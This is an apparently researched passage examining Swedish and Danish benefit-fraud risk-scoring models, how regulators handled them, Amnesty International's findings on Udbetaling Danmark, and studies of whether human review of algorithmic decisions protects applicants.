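The agency had received warnings about its risk scoring for years. In 2016, according to Lighthouse Reports, the Swedish Integrity Committee called it "citizen profiling" and considered the danger to privacy extreme. The agency replied to the ISF's 2018 report that it was unclear whether the inspectorate had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The objection had some merit, since fairness has many definitions. But the agency then wrote its own test, which was much easier to pass, and kept the results secret.

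In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people and was violating the GDPR, according to Computer Weekly. The journalists received a partly redacted copy of the officer's note, so the reasoning is difficult to assess. In the 2025 answer to parliament, Tenje wrote that changes to the Social Insurance Code now gave the agency explicit support for using personal data in its checks. The word "now" suggests that the earlier support was less explicit, although more general rules may still have given the agency a sufficient basis.

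When the journalists presented their results in 2024, Anders Viseth, the agency's head of analytics, did not question them. He said that the models were among the most accurate the agency had, that it needed to use its resources cost-effectively and that it followed discrimination law. Asked whether the agency should be more open, he answered, "I don't think we need to be." The agency also said that its models found more mistakes than random selection did. This is probably true, but it does not rebut the finding about women, because a model can be better than chance overall and still flag too many people in one group for investigation.

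As late as May 2025, Försäkringskassan (2025) told the government that risk profiles were an effective way to prevent benefit crime. It said it used machine learning to create them only "to a limited extent". In the same document, it listed discrimination as a risk of using AI and admitted it had found it hard to estimate the effects of its AI applications in general.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened its inspection on 19 June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article and asked which personal data the agency used, how many people this affected and whether the agency had assessed the risks to them. IMY planned to ask more precise questions about lawfulness later.

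The agency replied on 5 September that it had taken the model out of use just over a month earlier, which means around the end of July or the beginning of August. IMY closed the case on 18 November. According to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), there was no reason to investigate further because the processing IMY had intended to examine had ended and the agency had no current plans to resume it. The two-page decision does not address whether the model had been lawful.

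The Swedish authority had a practical reason to stop, since it has limited staff and the immediate risk was gone, but it could have continued. Its letter had asked only about current conditions, which made it easy for the agency to end the inspection by withdrawing the model. The Dutch data protection authority, by contrast, fined the minister in 2021 partly for a nationality indicator that the childcare benefits office had removed from its model three years earlier. In Sweden, parents whom the model had wrongly flagged since 2013 received no answer about whether the agency had been allowed to score them.

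The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model in order to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI Act. It did not plan to bring the model back, because it now received data on absences directly from employers and expected these to be fairly accurate. If this works, it is a better method, because an employer's record can show that a parent was at work on the day in question, whereas a risk score only shows that the parent resembles others who made mistakes. However, the withdrawal applied to temporary parental allowance, and in May 2025 the agency had said it used most of its risk profiles to check payments it had already made. The closed inspection did not cover its profiles for other benefits.

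Ending the use of a model also does not ensure equal treatment, because officials can treat groups differently too. Riksrevisionen (2026), Sweden's national audit office, examined how seven state agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, worked against ethnic discrimination. The Social Insurance Agency had discovered that its caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish. They sent these people letters instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. The agency found this by having colleagues listen to one another's calls and discuss cases together, which a statistical audit of a model could not replace.

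The auditors concluded that the agencies seldom looked for discrimination on their own initiative. The Social Insurance Agency had sometimes compared refusal rates for people born in Sweden and abroad, but only the police, of the seven agencies, had used such a comparison to look for signs of ethnic discrimination. Several agencies were unsure whether data protection rules allowed them to process data on people's origins for this purpose. Riksrevisionen pointed out that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and that most of the agencies had not investigated which methods they could use. The ISF's 2018 study had already shown that at least a supervisory body could run this kind of check on a risk-scoring model.

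Sweden's Equality Ombudsman can examine the Social Insurance Agency's decisions, but its supervision relies mainly on individual complaints. This works when an official insults someone, but it works badly for a risk-scoring model, because a parent who does not know that a model picked them, or how often it picks other people, has little basis for a complaint. No complaint about ethnic discrimination in decisions by the seven agencies had led to consequences for the agencies. In *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026), the government accepted the auditors' criticism. It instructed the ombudsman to help agencies investigate such risks, including those from AI and automated decisions, and to report back by 1 March 2028.

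## What documents and interviews show about Denmark's benefit-fraud models

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice*, published in November 2024, draws on redacted documents, interviews and a few official totals. These show fairly well how Denmark's fraud-detection system works, but not how many people it has wronged. At the time, no outsider had data on the Danish models like the random sample that let auditors in Sweden estimate how often a model flagged parents who had made no mistake.

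Between May 2022 and April 2024, the researchers held 34 interviews, nine of them with officials, and two focus groups with 12 disabled people in total. They also sent records requests to Udbetaling Danmark, the employment ministry, the data protection authority and four municipalities. Udbetaling Danmark released partial descriptions of four models, but it blacked out many of the inputs, withheld the code and the data, and turned down a joint audit. Advocacy organisations helped find the benefit recipients, and the researchers struggled to find people who dared to describe a fraud investigation, so the participants are not a cross-section of recipients.

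### An authority without employees

Udbetaling Danmark pays out about 260 billion kroner a year but has no employees of its own. The pension institution ATP supplies all its staff and computer systems, under an agreement exempt from the usual rules for public contracts. ATP's staff design the fraud models, and a private IT company, NNIT, develops the maternity benefit models to ATP's specifications. ATP told Amnesty International that it sets NNIT no data protection or human rights requirements for this work because the company does not carry out the checks itself. This reason is weak because a developer's choices can affect who gets flagged even if it never handles a case.

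Udbetaling Danmark's board is responsible for ensuring that ATP does its job, but officials said in an interview that the board had little power over ATP's rules on data security and ethics. The employment ministry supervises the board but has no power to tell Udbetaling Danmark how to process cases. Municipalities run the checks on some benefits, including sick pay, and investigate many of the people the models flag.

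In 2015, the government and the municipalities' association agreed to set up the Joint Data Unit, which links the registers. Sections 12 and 12a to 12c of the Act on Udbetaling Danmark let it combine data about recipients and their households without their consent. Parliament granted this access in stages. According to *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning*, a 2019 analysis by Birgitte Arent Eiriksson for the think tank Justitia, the agency's access to personal data had expanded steadily since 2012.

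Amnesty International and Udbetaling Danmark disagree about what data the unit collects. Amnesty lists ten sources, including health data from Denmark's regions, and describes the result as mass surveillance. Udbetaling Danmark's board replied in a statement to the employment minister that the unit uses nine registers from five public authorities, plus the agency's own case systems, and has no legal right to use sensitive data (Udbetaling Danmark, 2024). The board also denied using data from social media, private companies or electronic tracking, although the newspaper *Politiken* had reported that the agency used geolocation data.

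The two accounts may differ less on health data than they appear to. The board confirmed that the unit uses records of people's contact with municipalities and regions as a sign of where they are. The regions run Denmark's hospitals, so such a record might reveal that someone has sought treatment even if it contains no diagnosis. The board's denial about social media covers only the data unit. The agency confirmed to Amnesty International that caseworkers may look at public profiles once they have opened a case.

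### From a list to a decision

Danish officials check benefit cases in three steps. They review an application before granting the benefit, follow up on some cases later, and investigate in depth if something seems odd. The fraud models belong to the third step, so they score people who already receive the benefit.

Software first removes everyone it classifies as irrelevant to a particular check. In the check for pensioners who have moved abroad without reporting it, this step removes 98% of pensioners, according to Udbetaling Danmark. The software then ranks the rest by how much reason officials have to question their cases. The control team takes cases from this list, decides which deserve investigation, and passes some on to municipalities. A caseworker then collects evidence, hears the person and decides whether to stop or reduce the benefit. The board stressed that Danish authorities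 may not let software make this decision. People who disagree with it can appeal to the national appeals board.

In its standard letter, Copenhagen tells people that it has opened a case about where they live and that they "have been selected in a registry comparison". It invites them to send a lease or bank statement but does not explain why they were selected. An official in the city's control unit said that recipients often phoned to ask what the letter meant. Under Danish law, an authority must share unfavourable facts before it decides, but it does not have to disclose that an algorithm selected the case.

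Most cases still start with a report from a member of the public or another authority. A member of the control team estimated that it handled 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, of which about 1,800 came from data searches. The official would have liked to take more cases from the searches, but the law obliges the team to take those that neighbours and other authorities report. In Copenhagen, register searches led to 80 investigations of people's residence in 2023, while 329 came from other public authorities and 11 from citizens.

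### Sixty models, or six?

The reported figure of about 60 models dates from 2019, and it is unclear what it counts. Amnesty International describes about 60 models that look for fraud in one passage, and up to 60 algorithms for "fraud detection and other purposes" in another. *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), an opinion by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), reports that Udbetaling Danmark told the data protection authority in 2023 about six control tools that use artificial intelligence. The larger figure may include simple rule-based searches, such as a search for people receiving two benefits that cannot be combined.

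The four models that Amnesty International could examine all use machine learning:

| Model | What it looks for | How it works | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Employment | Sham jobs behind claims for maternity benefit | Learns from known fraud cases | Length of contract, pay rise before the leave, family ties to the company, whether the person returned to the job |
| Unusual Sickness Absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | Groups similar cases to reveal unusual ones | Blacked out |
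| Really Single | Couples who claim supplements for single people | Looks for unusual cases | Size of home, number of rooms, income, time in the area and country, past partner |
| Model Abroad | People who have left Denmark without reporting it | Learns from past cases | Citizenship, entry and exit, property, bank account, income, unknown spouse |

Fictitious Employment is weak because ATP trained it on only 25 to 30 cases, all apparently from 2016. The model compares how common each characteristic is among these cases with how common it is among other claims. If five of 25 fraudsters worked for a relative's company, the model would put the share at 20%, but with so few cases the true share could easily be anywhere from 7% to 41%. If investigators had concentrated on badly paid mothers in 2016, the model would have learned to do the same.

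Really Single measures how unusual each recipient is. It splits recipients into smaller and smaller groups, for example by whether their home is larger than 150 square metres, and counts how many splits it takes before each person is alone in a group. Someone with an unusual combination of home, income and family history is alone after fewer splits than someone who resembles thousands of others. The model does not learn from fraud cases, so the idea that unusual people are more likely to hide a partner comes from its designers.

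Amnesty International argues that such scores amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. Udbetaling Danmark denies this, saying that its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and serve to pay benefits correctly. Its board added that the models do not predict future behaviour, which is fair, because they estimate whether a current payment is wrong. The board also said that the agency can explain all the models' calculations, but outsiders cannot check this while the agency keeps the details secret.

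### How often a flag led to a decision

Before publication, Udbetaling Danmark gave Amnesty International totals for three checks in 2023. The last column follows from the agency's figures:

| Check | Cases the team took from the list | Investigations opened | Benefit stopped or reduced | Decisions per 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status (Really Single) | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46 |
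| Pensioners abroad (Model Abroad) | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10 |
| Parental leave (includes Fictitious Employment) | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35 |

The agency warned that some investigations it opened in 2023 ended later, so the decisions did not all result from the investigations listed beside them. Amnesty International concludes that 54% of the single-status investigations and almost 90% of the pension ones led to no action. These percentages are reasonable approximations if the number of cases was fairly steady, but they would overstate the share that led to no action if the agency had opened many more cases in 2023 than in 2022. An investigation without a decision does not prove that the person was innocent, since officials may have been unable to establish the facts.

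Even with these reservations, Model Abroad did badly. The agency's own quality measure doesn't show this, because it is the share of cases taken from the list that the control team considers worth investigating. By that measure, Model Abroad (69%) was almost as good as Really Single (71%), although its investigations led to a decision less than a quarter as often.

An official in Copenhagen's control unit said that when the agency sent cases, "more often than not there is no fraud", and that the models seemed to have been built by people without casework experience. The figures for all three checks fit the remark about fraud, but they don't show whether the models find fraud more often than random selection would. If one pensioner in 100 had secretly moved abroad, a model that was right in ten of every 100 cases it flagged would do ten times better than chance. To make that comparison, the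 agency would have to investigate a random sample.

The argument about proportionality has a similar gap. Amnesty International contrasts the millions of people whose data the agency processes with the few thousand it investigates. The board replied that the 36 pension decisions of 2023 concerned 9.2 million kroner, about 256,000 each, and that the same check had uncovered another 12.5 million in 2024 by mid-November. It also argued, correctly, that the software must process pensioners' data to rule out 98% of them, but this does not show that the check needs so much data about everyone. It would be useful to compare the check with tips from neighbours, which must also lead to some fruitless investigations, but the published figures give no success rate for tips.

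### Households that look unusual

A chart that ranks the inputs to Really Single suggests that housing weighs heavily in its results. Officials said they would be suspicious if, for example, 20 adults were registered in a two-room flat. They acknowledged that the building register contains many mistakes because owners do not always report changes.

Amnesty International argues that a search for unusual living arrangements risks singling out migrants, disabled people, older people and the poor. For migrants, it cites a 2022 study which found that 3% of older people in Denmark's majority population lived in extended families, compared with 14% of Arab elders, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Udbetaling Danmark rejected the claim that discrimination is built into its models, but did not explain why.

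The study shows that household size is associated with origin, so there is a serious risk that the model flags more migrants, but the study does not show that this happens. The software may classify a grandmother who lives with her son's family as unusual. A caseworker should be able to clear her quickly, because the agency's guidelines define cohabitation as sharing a household with someone a person could legally marry. But under the same guidelines, the concept has no fixed boundaries and people can count as cohabiting without being a couple. This gives caseworkers a lot of discretion and makes it hard for two friends who share a flat to prove their innocence.

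The evidence about income is more direct. According to the agency's documents, the model uses income partly to find people who earn so little that they could hardly manage alone. This is sensible because a hidden partner may be paying their bills. But low income doesn't distinguish a single mother who does manage on very little from one with a hidden partner, so the input singles out poor people by design. It is not known how much it raises their scores.

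The best-known story in the report concerns a pensioner whose wife had moved into a nursing home because of her disability. His municipality wrote that the couple now had two addresses and should register as separated. They had been married for 46 years, and he had to sign a statement that they did not intend to divorce. The case shows how badly an administrative category can fit a disabled person's life, but it is poor evidence about the models, because the letter came from the municipality and nothing shows that an algorithm had flagged him.

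Much of the other testimony also concerns officials. One woman, severely injured in the Iraq war, described four years of municipal work placements before she received an early retirement pension. Disabled people said they were repeatedly asked about conditions that could not improve. Several also feared that municipalities were reading their Facebook pages. In 2019, according to the Danish broadcaster DR, 90 of 93 municipal control teams used social media. One of them, in Vejen, had concluded from a woman's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and demanded 12,500 kroner back. The appeals board overturned the decision.

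Some participants also said that private pension insurers hired detectives to watch people. The board replied that the data unit uses no detectives and does not work with insurers. Amnesty International had attributed the practice to the insurers, so the reply does not contradict the testimony.

### Citizenship and ties abroad

The documents show that Model Abroad uses citizenship as an input. The model estimates the strength of each person's ties to other countries, and the agency concentrates on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Denmark has agreements that make checks simpler within the EEA. An official said that retired foreigners have more reason to leave because they often have family in their country of origin.

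Amnesty International calls this direct discrimination. Udbetaling Danmark replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that the check selects only people with weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties elsewhere. Foreign citizenship has a low weight and cannot by itself create more than a weak tie.

This makes the model milder than Amnesty International's description suggests, but citizenship can still decide a close case. For example, two pensioners, one a Danish citizen and the other Moroccan, might have equally weak ties to Denmark, the same travel history and similar flats in Morocco. If citizenship raises the Moroccan pensioner's tie to Morocco from weak to medium, only that pensioner risks an investigation.

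Whether using citizenship as an input is unlawful depends on whether the agency needs it. The Dutch data protection authority found the benefits office's use of nationality discriminatory, partly because residence status would have served the purpose better. Amnesty International proposes tax residence as the Danish alternative, but this may not work, since someone who leaves without telling anyone can still appear in the registers as a resident. A better objection is that if citizenship counts for as little as the agency says in its defence, the model could probably do without it.

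The board also argued that citizenship is not sensitive personal data. It has a good case, because the GDPR's list of sensitive data includes ethnic origin but not citizenship. But this does not settle whether the model discriminates, because unequal treatment by nationality can also be unlawful, as it was in the Dutch case.

Some unequal treatment of migrants comes from the law and would exist without any model. A family can claim full child benefit only if one parent has lived or worked in Denmark for six of the past ten years, so newly arrived refugees receive a fraction of it. In 2023, the European Committee on Social Rights found this period excessive. The Danish government considers the rule compatible with human rights law, and its labour market agency noted that refugees can receive other, basic benefits.

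### Why nobody could calculate error rates by group

Amnesty International asked how many people in each group the models had flagged and how many of those cases involved fraud or error. Udbetaling Danmark answered that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrites the information about high-risk cases. It had used performance measures while developing the model but had not documented them.

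Deleting old scores protects people's privacy, as Amnesty International acknowledges, but the agency could have kept totals for each group. It already processes citizenship and place of birth from the population register, so the main obstacle to keeping totals for these characteristics seems to be that it does not save the results.

The explanation also fits poorly with what officials had told the researchers in January 2024, which was that they tried to make the models catch roughly the same share of real errors in each group. This requires data on which group each person belongs to and an estimate of the errors that the models miss. The agency may have run a rough test during development and thrown the results away, in which case it has no evidence to offer now. Even a good result would not have shown how often the models flagged innocent people.

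*Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), an article in a Nordic law journal, concludes that the machine-learning checks on child benefit discriminate by gender. This is plausible, since a check on supplements for single parents presumably concerns mostly mothers. The article describes access to the models' criteria as very limited, so its conclusion probably comes from legal analysis and not from measured error rates for women and men.

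### What Danish oversight bodies have done

Three years before *Coded Injustice*, Denmark's national human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, had already warned in *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* (2021) that nobody had a complete overview of how Danish authorities used artificial intelligence, and called this a threat to legal certainty. In related recommendations, it asked authorities to assess each model's risk of discrimination and supervisory bodies to cooperate more closely.

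Udbetaling Danmark's board says supervision is already sufficient, and lists internal and external auditors, the appeals board and the data protection authority. The employment ministry told Amnesty International that an audit had found no sign of legal breaches. But the appeals board sees only decisions that people contest, so it will rarely hear from someone a model flagged and a caseworker cleared.

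The data protection authority told Amnesty International that it could step in only after a complaint or inquiry, but it is doubtful that the law limits it in this way. The authority collected the information about the six control tools for its own survey of artificial intelligence in the public sector. Its Swedish counterpart, which has the same powers under the GDPR, opened an inspection after reading a news investigation. The Danish authority may have lacked staff or had other priorities, but it did not have to wait for a complaint from people who do not know that a model picked them.

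Members of parliament have been told more about the checks than the public has. In August 2023 the committee on digitalisation received a confidential answer that, according to the board, was more detailed than anything the agency had released. The employment committee later received it too. Confidentiality lets politicians ask about details that could help fraudsters, but it also prevents voters from judging whether those politicians asked the right questions.

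The parliamentary ombudsman's opinion of 27 February 2025 concerned secrecy and did not examine whether the models were fair or lawful. In April 2024 a journalist had asked Udbetaling Danmark for its data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of using personal data. The agency released parts of it but withheld some information that it said was wrong and therefore irrelevant. It said the employee who wrote the assessment had been misinformed and that an appendix corrected some of the errors. Before releasing the document, the agency also inserted the word "can" into several headings because it considered the originals incorrect.

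Folketingets Ombudsmand disagreed with the agency and found the missing facts relevant in principle, because the agency had partly based its assessment of the risks on them. The ombudsman reasoned that the public could not check an authority's reasoning if the authority could leave out whatever it later considered wrong. The ombudsman also criticised other aspects of how the agency had handled the request and asked it to reopen the case. During the inquiry, the agency released more material, including much of an appendix on the tools it uses.

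The dispute revealed a problem more serious than the secrecy, which was that Udbetaling Danmark had, by its own account, used some incorrect information to assess the risks to people's privacy. The flawed document was the final version of the impact assessment, and the agency had relied on it when answering the data protection authority's questions in 2023.

Danish ombudsmen can also investigate a computer system on their own initiative. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023) followed press reports about software that municipalities use to pay social assistance. The ombudsman found it worrying that many people had wrongly had their benefits cut, and questioned whether the system had been ready for use. Those people could see the error in their payments, but someone whom a fraud model wrongly flags may only receive a letter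 about a registry comparison.

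## What changes for applicants and caseworkers, and whether human review works

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Udbetaling Danmark, Trelleborg and Gothenburg have all defended their software by saying that people make the decisions. This can be true and still give applicants little protection. To catch the software's mistakes, an official needs to see why it produced a result, have time to examine the case and be free to reach a different conclusion. If the software is sometimes wrong, officials should sometimes override it, mainly in those cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that officials' training should cover the software's known errors, and that overriding it should not hurt their careers in an office that counts finished cases.

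Human review clearly fell short in two of the systems. Officials at the Dutch benefits office could not see why the risk model had selected an application. In Gothenburg, the person who formally decided the school placements had not seen them.

Denmark's 2023 totals give a rough idea of how often officials disagree with a model. Udbetaling Danmark's control team took 511 cases from the model's list of pensioners who might have moved abroad and dropped 160. Caseworkers investigated the other 351, but there were only 36 decisions to stop or reduce a pension that year, so the caseworkers clearly did more than confirm what the model proposed. The control team still passed on some 300 cases that apparently led to nothing, which means human review protected pensioners more from losing money than from being investigated.

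### What changed in Trelleborg's offices

*Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) reports on 11 interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers in Trelleborg between 2017 and 2019. The staff said they spent less time on routine calculations and more on appeals, complicated cases and plans for getting people into work. They also said that online applications were easier to read than paper ones, and that most applicants no longer had to send in documents to prove their income and expenses.

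One caseworker also liked being able to concentrate on the rules instead of on applicants who might be "disappointed, angry, or threatening". A caseworker who never meets applicants may be less swayed by sympathy or dislike, but is less likely to hear about something the form does not ask for.

In *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, an earlier article on the same municipality, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that staff were eager to stress that a person always controls the decisions. Their own description of the work doesn't quite support this. A caseworker judged whether the applicant was willing to work and drew up an activity plan, which the software later checked along with the applicant's finances. When the software then made the decision alone, the caseworker's judgement was only an input, and came too early to catch any mistake the software made.

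At first, caseworkers handled all refusals. A manager said in October 2018 that refusals were much harder to program than approvals, because there are many possible reasons and the municipality must justify each one. From June 2019 the software could also refuse applications, although caseworkers still reviewed the complicated ones. Human review therefore became less common for refusals, the decisions applicants had most reason to question.

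Applicants did not necessarily know any of this. "We don't say the robot manages your application," said one caseworker, who explained that staff told people it was "read automatically". The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* argues that automated decisions in Finland leave citizens to find the errors. This is hard for people who may think an official has read their form. Trelleborg's help desk explained refusals and how to appeal, but its staff would not write the appeal because they did not want to be blamed if it failed.

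The caseworkers felt that the software had relieved them of some responsibility for decisions, but the public may disagree. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. They held these bodies less responsible when an outside company had developed the algorithm, as one had in Trelleborg.

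These interviews are good evidence of how the staff understood their work, but weaker evidence of how well it went. Some of the managers were responsible for promoting the model to other municipalities. The researchers interviewed no applicants and did not test whether the decisions were fair.

### Other municipalities and countries

Caseworkers elsewhere in Sweden reported similar advantages, with more reservations. For *Automatisering* (2020), Svensson interviewed managers and caseworkers in several municipalities and found that automation could free up resources but also risked eroding social work. A 2023 Lund University presentation by Svensson describes caseworkers who feel surer of their discretion, meet clients more often and handle more cases, but also have new administrative tasks.

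Automation led to more meetings in some places, while Trelleborg's caseworkers decided on money without seeing applicants. Both were possible because Trelleborg had divided the work. The caseworkers who helped people find jobs met them regularly, and those who handled payments usually did not. An applicant could therefore have more contact with the municipality than before and still never talk to anyone about a refused expense.

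In Nacka, a municipality near Stockholm, a caseworker instead considered every decision the software proposed. In principle, this is much closer to real human review. Judging whether it works would require data on how many proposals the caseworkers changed and how many of those changes were correct.

FEPS's *AI, automation, and public authority* (2026) examines cases in Finland, Norway and Sweden. It concludes from interviews and documents that automation moves judgement and accountability between software, organisations and officials without removing the need for either, and that it also creates new work. Trade unions, including the one that employs Simon Vinge, helped to run the programme behind the study, and their members benefit if agencies believe they still need staff. But the managers in Trelleborg, who had good reason to praise the software, also said they needed people to develop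 it and to deal with difficult refusals.

### Stricter decisions in 800 case files

*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) examined the decisions in 800 social assistance cases from four medium-sized Swedish municipalities, half from before the municipality introduced robotic process automation and half from after. The decisions were far less generous afterwards, but the use of the software had no statistically significant relation to the outcome.

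Both findings can be true. Swedish social assistance has two parts, a national standard that is the same across the country and compensation for other reasonable expenses. Applications outside the standard fail much more often. If they became more common, the overall approval rate would fall even if officials and software treated every kind of application exactly as before. Here is an invented example:

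| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Within the standard | 270 of 300 approved (90%) | 180 of 200 approved (90%) |
| Outside the standard | 40 of 100 approved (40%) | 80 of 200 approved (40%) |
| All applications | 310 of 400 approved (78%) | 260 of 400 approved (65%) |

This is probably not the whole explanation, because Stranz and colleagues found that generosity fell especially sharply for applications outside the standard, while in the example nothing changes within that group. Caseworkers may have become stricter about such expenses for reasons unrelated to the software, such as tighter budgets or new local guidelines.

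A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made in the same period, and there were often many. Nacka, for example, moved social assistance to a new board for work and business in 2016, introduced online applications in April 2017 and added the software that December. If approvals had fallen there between 2015 and 2018, any of the three changes could have been the cause. The applicants may also have been different people with different needs.

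The lack of a significant relation also does not prove that the software had no effect. In a simple comparison of two groups of 400 cases, chance can produce a difference of about seven percentage points in the approval rate, so the study could have missed an effect of that size. The software could also have affected decisions indirectly. A caseworker who reads an online form instead of talking to the applicant may learn less about why an unusual expense is necessary, which would matter most for expenses outside the standard. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the pattern.

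A better test would compare municipalities that automated with ones that did not over the same years, or introduce the software across municipalities in a random order. If approvals fell equally with and without the software, it would be an unlikely cause. Until someone does this, the case files and the drop in Trelleborg's payments are reasons to worry about what happened to applicants, but not enough evidence to blame the software.

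### Do people follow a computer when it is wrong?

Automation bias means following a computer's advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Both are hard to study in a real welfare office, where the right answer is often unknown, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

In an early Dutch experiment, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, and another experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

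More recent work also suggests that blind obedience is not the main problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so when the advice was wrong, the two groups probably followed it more than 9% and 3.9% of the time.

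These results are less reassuring about unfair advice, which is harder to recognise than a plain mistake. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. According to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Human oversight therefore did not make up for the difference between the two systems.

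This weakens the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's argument that unequal selection does no harm because an investigator decides. But the comparison is imperfect, because a recruiter can't look up who would have been the best employee, whereas a benefits investigator can ask an employer whether a parent was at work. The experiment is therefore more relevant to officials who choose whom to investigate than to those who establish whether an application contained an error.

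Officials may also fail to correct the recommendations that most need it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

In interviews for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, most public officials who used algorithmic tools said they combined the tool with their own judgement, while some said they ignored it and few said they deferred to it. But people are not always aware of what influences them. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in which caseworkers at employment agencies received predictions of how long each job seeker would be unemployed. The agencies wanted them to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their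 beliefs and behaviour, but not in the way the agencies intended. An agency therefore can't assume that a prediction will have the effect it planned, even when its staff take it seriously.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The problem here is that people used advice that agreed with their prejudice, not that they trusted computers too much.

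A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find this selective pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. They may also have differed from the earlier participants, or have known which answers would look good. The results are consistent with all of these explanations, so they are weak evidence that officials are not prone to the pattern.

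Other studies also suggest that people follow advice selectively. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. If so, a good model will have the least influence where an official is mistaken. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when American judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice, and that black people received longer sentences. Some judges outperform the algorithms, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from the advice.

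Human review can make the outcomes of a fair model unfair if officials overrule it more often for one group than another. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and officials clear 80 in the first group but only 50 in the second. People in the second group are then two and a half times as likely to remain under suspicion, even though clearing 130 of 200 people overall looks like a sign of independent judgment. An agency that wants to show that its human review works should therefore publish how often officials overrule the software for each group, and whether those decisions were right.

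### Where human review has worked

Human oversight did help in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection. Social workers decided which families to investigate, and some of the workers had an algorithm's advice. Those with the advice were more efficient, and their investigations showed smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social position than when workers decided alone. The disparities were also smaller than the researchers estimated they would be if the algorithm decided alone, but this comparison is less certain because the algorithm never made decisions by itself.

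*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) supports the same conclusion. It examined decisions by child protection workers who sometimes saw incorrect risk scores. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The paper also cites research suggesting that people can rely too much on a computer when they are short of time or their tasks are complex, and that they rely on it less when they have to answer to others.

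Unlike many welfare officials, these workers had their own information about the family and could use it before an investigation began. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency sent the applicants with the highest scores straight to a control investigation, so officials had no chance to stop the investigation before it started. Udbetaling Danmark's control team did screen cases first, but the poor results of its pension investigations suggest that screening alone is not enough.

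Telling people how biased a model is can also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without professional experience made simulated parole decisions, first on their own, then with an AI's recommendation, and also with an explanation of how biased the AI was. The explanation made their decisions fairer. But an agency can give its staff this explanation only if it has measured the bias, and Udbetaling Danmark says it does not hold the data needed to do so.

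### The burden of a check that finds nothing

When a model wrongly flags someone, human review takes the form of an investigation. A good investigator will reach the right decision, but only after the person has collected documents, answered questions and perhaps waited for money. Records of final decisions would not show these burdens, even if every decision were correct.

A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that Trelleborg normally spot-checked every tenth application, and that those applicants had to send in their documents and might wait longer for a decision. Recipients reapply every month, so if the checks fell at random, someone who needed help for a year had a 72% chance of being checked at least once. A delay of a few days can matter a great deal to people who have little or no other money.

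A risk-scoring model concentrates this burden, which random checks would spread evenly. It can select the same people repeatedly, because characteristics such as income and family situation often stay the same from one application to the next. Unless the agency takes earlier checks into account, a person it has just cleared may soon get another high score.

Suppose a check delays payment by two weeks, and a model wrongly flags 250 of 10,000 honest applicants in one group and 110 of 10,000 in another. Even if officials clear them all, the first group has waited an extra 500 weeks in total and the second 220, and an appeal cannot restore that time. This may be partly why a right of appeal does little to reassure people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.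 People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted such systems, even when the researchers paid them for realistic answers.

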